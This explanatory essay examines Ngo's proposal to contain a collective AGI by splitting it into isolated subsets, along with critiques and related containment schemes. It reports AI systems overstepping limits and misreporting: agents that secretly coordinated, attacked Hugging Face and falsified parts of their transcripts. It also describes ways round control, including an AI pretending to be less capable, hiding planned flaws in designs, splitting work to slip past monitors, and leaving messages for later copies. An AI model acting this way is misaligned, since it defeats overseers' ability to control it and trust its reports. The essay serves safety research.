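| It persuades its handlers to give it more power or freedom | 80% |
| It spreads political ideas that favour it and its fellow AIs | 50% |
| It escapes and makes more copies of itself | 30% |
| Something else happens that the commenter had not thought of | 80% |

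The outcomes are separate possibilities, so the AI could escape without winning anyone over. The figures are guesses, but they point to a weakness in the premise. Separation keeps a member away from the rest of the collective but not from people, and plant designers need to work with people. The AI could also ask for more power by saying its job requires it, and sometimes this would be true.

Ngo does not appear to have answered any of the comments. His post contains a partial answer, because he offered separation only as an extra layer of security. If a full collective would escape more often than a single member, a 30% chance of escape is an improvement, but it would still be far too high for a widely used system.

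Another commenter compared containment with ordinary computer security, where attackers and defenders are about equally clever and systems get broken "sometimes but not always". On this view, people should start to worry once an AI is about as clever as the people containing it. Someone objected in reply that this balance is very dangerous if an escaped AGI could take over the world, but acceptable if it could do only a little damage.

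The first commenter replied that a bank loses about as much as a hacker gains, so both have similar reasons to spend money. The commenter inferred from this that an attacker with as much time and intellect as the defender wins between 10% and 90% of the time. But an AI is worth running only if it does more intellectual work than its security team, since otherwise its owner could pay the team to do that work instead. A general AI of about human level would therefore probably have thought more about its box's weaknesses than the people guarding it had.

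That last step needs more support, because an AI that spends its day running a power plant is not spending that time on escape, and it would have to hide any planning from its monitors. One security team can also design a protocol that protects a thousand plants, but any flaw that one member finds in it will exist at the other plants too.

### Enforcing the limits

Even if a small subset of the collective is safe, somebody may use a large one. Ngo admitted that if AGI spread widely, it seemed likely, at first glance, that somebody would give a full collective an insecure task or a single member unrestricted internet access. He thought this would be easier to prevent if developers kept the code secret, which they have commercial reasons to do, and rented out copies through the cloud. The provider could then set stricter rules for customers who rent more of the collective. The full collective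 would do only batched tasks with short outputs, while small subsets would have more freedom. If several developers built AGIs, they could agree to run them on the same or similar platforms and enforce the rules there.

One commenter compared Ngo's idea to an intelligence dial that runs from harmless to capable of taking over the world. There may be no warning near the dangerous end. For example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips becomes a better factory worker as its intelligence rises. It then realises that people can switch it off, so it cooperates until it is clever enough to break out. Nobody can say exactly how much intelligence is too much, because that depends on the security and on what the AI can control, so each company has a reason to turn the dial slightly higher than its competitors do. The AI may even pretend to be less capable so that people turn the dial up. The commenter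 thought a dial could still be useful if a single cautious laboratory knew how to build AGI.

Companies already sell teams of agents that search the web, although Ngo would give larger groups less access. A rental limit would also be easy to evade. The agents in Park and colleagues' experiments communicated through a shared folder, so a customer could rent five members separately and connect them in much the same way. The provider would have to monitor how customers combine members as well as how many they rent.

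Secrecy is a weaker safeguard than Ngo hoped. Moonshot lets anyone download the weights of its Kimi models, including the one behind the web-research swarm. Anyone who does so can run as many copies as they can afford and give them whatever access they like. Cost is still an obstacle to running a very large collective. Simon Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents produced across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Limits on large amounts of computing power might therefore work better than limits that depend on secret code, at least until the price falls.

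### The Alignment Newsletter's assessment

The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, covered the proposal as part of Ngo's whole sequence. Its summary describes sandboxing a collective by reducing its population or limiting the channels between its members. The summary lists as an advantage that operators can change the system's effective intelligence after training, without potentially expensive retraining.

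The contributor who wrote the summary agreed that multi-agent safety deserved more attention, and wanted researchers to build safety benchmarks for multi-agent systems and test Ngo's ideas on them. The contributor said evidence from current machine learning would make the ideas much more convincing. The newsletter's editor, Rohin Shah, found Ngo's picture of AGI plausible and important. Shah did not particularly expect any of the ideas to be substantially useful, but was not confident they would fail, and also hoped for experiments.

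Kim, Park, Samway and their colleagues have since measured how well different kinds of teams perform, but not whether splitting up a team with harmful aims makes it safer. A direct test would give a team a hidden harmful goal, then measure how much useful work and how much sabotage subsets of different sizes can do.

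## Controlling what the separated parts know and pass on

Members of a collective can remember a plan made before they were separated. Ngo called the flow of information between the parts "a crucial point, and cause for concern", and used his power plant example to show why. Before the separation, the full collective could design a plant with security flaws and share the blueprint with every member. When people later asked a small subset for a design, it could recite that blueprint. The even smaller subset running the finished plant would know where the flaws were and could exploit them.

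The full collective does the hard thinking before anyone limits its intelligence, and the subsets only have to remember the result. No member needs to escape from a sandbox or send a secret message for this to work. Ngo believed that people could contain a single member if it could not communicate with the rest beforehand. But in his power plant example, he would choose members because they already know the subject, and they would presumably have learned much of it by working with the rest. The example therefore seems to break his condition.

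Controlling what members remember might not be enough either. If the designers and operators are copies of one model, an operator might guess where a designer would have hidden a flaw, even if the two never agreed on one. Ngo does not discuss this possibility.

An inspector who checks each subset separately could easily miss such a plan. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's Claude for espionage in 2025. The group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other copies of Claude, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the overall operation. An inspector at a power plant might likewise see only a reasonable design and, years later, a reasonable adjustment to the controls.

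### Going back to an earlier version

Ngo considered strict version control, which would mean drawing the subsets from a version of the collective that had not yet thought about how to design flawed security systems. This would block any plan the collective made later. It would also deprive the subsets of anything useful the collective had learned since. People could give the subsets the useful results in writing, but would then have to check the documents for flaws.

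Ngo thought version control would be very difficult if the collective knew enough about people. Even with read-only access to the internet, it could predict how people were most likely to use it and plan accordingly. For example, if it knew that people wanted cheap energy, it could plan for a request to build a power plant before anyone made one. Every version clever enough to be useful might then already have plans.

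Operators would also have to find out when a plan began. The investigation of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests this could be hard. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents thought and did, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of the record. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first known message between the agents dates from 12 May, two months before the attack. One team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. A collective AGI would leave a much longer record, and its thoughts might be harder to follow.

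### Keeping the collective ignorant of people

Ngo found it more promising for operators to never give the full collective detailed information about human society, and to leave any work with real-world data to the subsets.

A collective that has never heard of power companies or security guards cannot easily plan how to deceive them. It could still adopt a general policy, such as hiding weaknesses in everything it designs, and leave the details to its members once they are deployed. But a few members would then have to work out those details alone, and separation is meant to limit them to their own intelligence.

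A few months before Ngo's post, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a similar idea called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it was not thinking about anything outside its sandbox. Such a model might solve very hard technical problems but be far worse at tricking people than a model that understands people.

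Hubinger refers to Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for the reasons to keep an AI ignorant of people. Ngo had commented on drafts of that post. The post's main example is an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city, and whose designs look good when its makers test it on invented cities. If the AGI knows a lot about human judgement, it may have learned to produce designs that people approve of, which are not always good designs. If it knows only about transit, a design that looks good is more likely to be good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which is a better measure of students who studied the subject than of students who studied past papers. The same reasoning applies when people check a plant design for hidden flaws, but it is weaker if they keep correcting the AGI until its designs pass, because they may select for flaws they can't see.

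Ngo's scheme would have more uses than STEM AI. Hubinger worried that a model confined to technical problems would have few applications, although advances such as cures for major diseases might make up for that. Ngo's subsets could take the full collective's discoveries and apply them in the world, but this also makes his scheme riskier. Hubinger pointed out that a model that thinks only about its sandbox could still create other models that think about the world outside. With STEM AI that would be an accident, whereas Ngo's operators would deliberately copy the collective's members and tell the copies about the world.

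The restriction would also keep the most capable system from doing some of the most important work. STEM AI cannot help align later AI systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on not thinking about people at all. Hubinger feared that STEM AI might therefore make powerful AI easier to build but no safer. Ngo's full collective would have the same limitation. A subset could work on alignment, but it would have only part of the collective's intelligence.

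#### Whether careful choice of data is enough

People disagree about whether developers could keep an AI ignorant by choosing its data carefully. One LessWrong writer argued that they could, with little or no loss of performance, if they filtered the training data and closed off every other source of information. The writer borrowed a demanding standard from the researcher davidad. Developers would use only data that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early and inaccurate theory of the atom.

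Commenters replied that the form and range of the problems would still reveal something about human technology and psychology. They also doubted that such an AI would be very useful. To design a faster computer chip, it would have to know how today's factories work, what tools are available, and what people want the chip to do. Very little of that would be the same in the octopuses' universe.

Ngo's collective has to work with the real laws of physics, so it could not meet davidad's standard. It doesn't need to, because Ngo requires only that it be ignorant of human society, and the physics of power sources reveals little about that. Designing a power plant reveals more, but Ngo leaves that task to the subsets.

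Today's leading models don't meet even Ngo's weaker condition, because they learn from vast amounts of human text. Even the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could consult their stored copy of the internet. Ngo was thinking of agents trained in a simulated world. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained that way would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video, so Ngo's condition was more realistic for the AGI he expected than for the models companies have built.

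Keeping an AGI ignorant of people would also conflict with other ways of making it safe. Ngo's own proposal to train agents on human instructions from early on would teach them something about the people instructing them. Garrabrant and Rohin Shah found a similar problem in a 2021 discussion. If people judge only an AI's results in physics, it need not learn much about them, but if they also judge how it reasons, their feedback will contain a lot of information about human thinking. Shah also thought that an AI could learn to reason much more easily from people than through something like evolution, so developers would probably prefer that approach, and this prediction has held up well.

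### Shutting subsets down before they report back

A subset that works in the world will learn about people, and could pass this on to the full collective. Ngo proposed shutting each subset down immediately after its task, without letting it report back. The full collective then couldn't learn from the subset's experience or use it to improve a plan. This would not stop a subset from acting on a plan it already had when it started.

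Ngo expected shutting down subsets to reduce performance, but plausibly not by much. Each new subset would have to learn its job without its predecessors' experience, so the loss would be small only if subsets learned quickly and inherited the collective's general knowledge of how to solve problems. The loss would probably be greater for running power plants than for designing them, because a plant may run for decades after the design work ends, and what its operators learn would be valuable at other plants.

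Some information would still have to return to the full collective. If a prototype fails, the collective may need to know why before it can correct its physics. People could remove place and company names from the report, but even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them, as Kumar and Garrabrant warned, especially if the puzzles stand in for human problems.

A subset might also leave information behind for later ones to find. Anderson reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, copies of it coordinated with agents in other test runs. Operators would therefore have to shut a subset down and also clear away whatever it had left in its surroundings.

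A commenter on Ngo's post raised a danger that none of these measures clearly prevents. AI design is itself an abstract subject, so a member could leave the collective knowing how to build a far more powerful AI and pass that knowledge to the outside world in output that looks harmless.

### Isolated agents that found one another

All of this assumes that operators can cut communication between agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated during a test of their hacking abilities, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

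The incident supports Ngo's reason for wanting separation, since communication made the agents more capable. But OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents learned to work together. That is a problem for Ngo's scheme, because the members of a collective AGI would have a lot of practice cooperating. OpenAI's agents also soon set up a new message board after OpenAI accidentally wiped out their first one while rebuilding part of its infrastructure.

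The agents seem to have looked for help mainly because they were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. This suggests a precaution Ngo did not mention. A subset that is too small for its task has a reason to seek out the rest of the collective, so operators should give it an easy way to stop and say that it cannot finish.

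The incident is weaker evidence about a carefully supervised deployment. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and its systems for monitoring their reasoning were not running. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. OpenAI reached these conclusions in hindsight, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so they may be too optimistic about a form of communication that nobody has seen before.

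OpenAI wasn't trying anything like collective separation, either. It was running tens of thousands of agents side by side on shared systems, whereas Ngo would put a few members on each task. The agents found one another during the test, and there is no sign that they had a plan beforehand. The incident is therefore evidence about whether operators can keep agents apart, but not about how well agents could carry out an earlier plan once separated.

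Since then, OpenAI has been building more isolated sandboxes and training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their original tasks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Governing exchanges instead of cutting them

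In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind would let agents communicate but regulate how they do it. They consider a "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents that are not individually general. For example, one agent might find company reports, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial analysis that none could do alone. The members of Ngo's collective are all general, and he imagines a developer who can decide which of them to deploy, whereas a patchwork AGI might arise among agents with many different owners and might go unnoticed at first. Cutting the agents off from one another would also destroy most of its value, because its intelligence comes from their exchanges.

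Tomašev and colleagues propose sandbox economies, markets where agents trade services under rules that people design. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such economies by whether people created them on purpose and by how easily things cross their boundaries. These boundaries range from fully open, where agents take part in the ordinary human economy, to sealed off for experiments. Tomašev and colleagues favour a boundary with a limited number of monitored openings. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and people would check the agents' outputs before they affected the world.

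Inside the market, firewalls would divide agents into compartments. For example, an agent that runs code would have to send any request to an agent with access to data through a slow, monitored gateway. A permanent record of transactions would let investigators trace harm to its origin. If a group of agents suddenly became much more capable, automatic controls could quarantine it or limit its computing power.

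These compartments resemble Ngo's subsets, but people can adjust how much passes between them. Tomašev and colleagues also propose a more modest version of his rule about ignorance. They would hide the market's structure and monitoring from the agents, and keep changing what the monitors look for so that agents could not learn to stay just below a fixed limit. This is much easier than hiding human society, and it can work with models trained on internet text.

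They acknowledge a "leakage problem", the old difficulty with boxing on the scale of a whole market. Human checks may fail if agents manipulate the checkers or produce more than people can read. Many of the proposed measures are also still undeveloped.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate visible exchanges without having to understand an AI's hidden reasoning. That advantage disappears if the agents communicate outside those exchanges, as OpenAI's did. Regulating exchanges would also do little about Ngo's flawed power plant, because members that already remember the blueprint don't need to exchange anything. But his scheme still needs at least one monitored gateway, because the collective's physics has to reach the plant's designers. The people at that gateway would have to find any flaw hidden by the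 full collective, which would be far more intelligent than they are.
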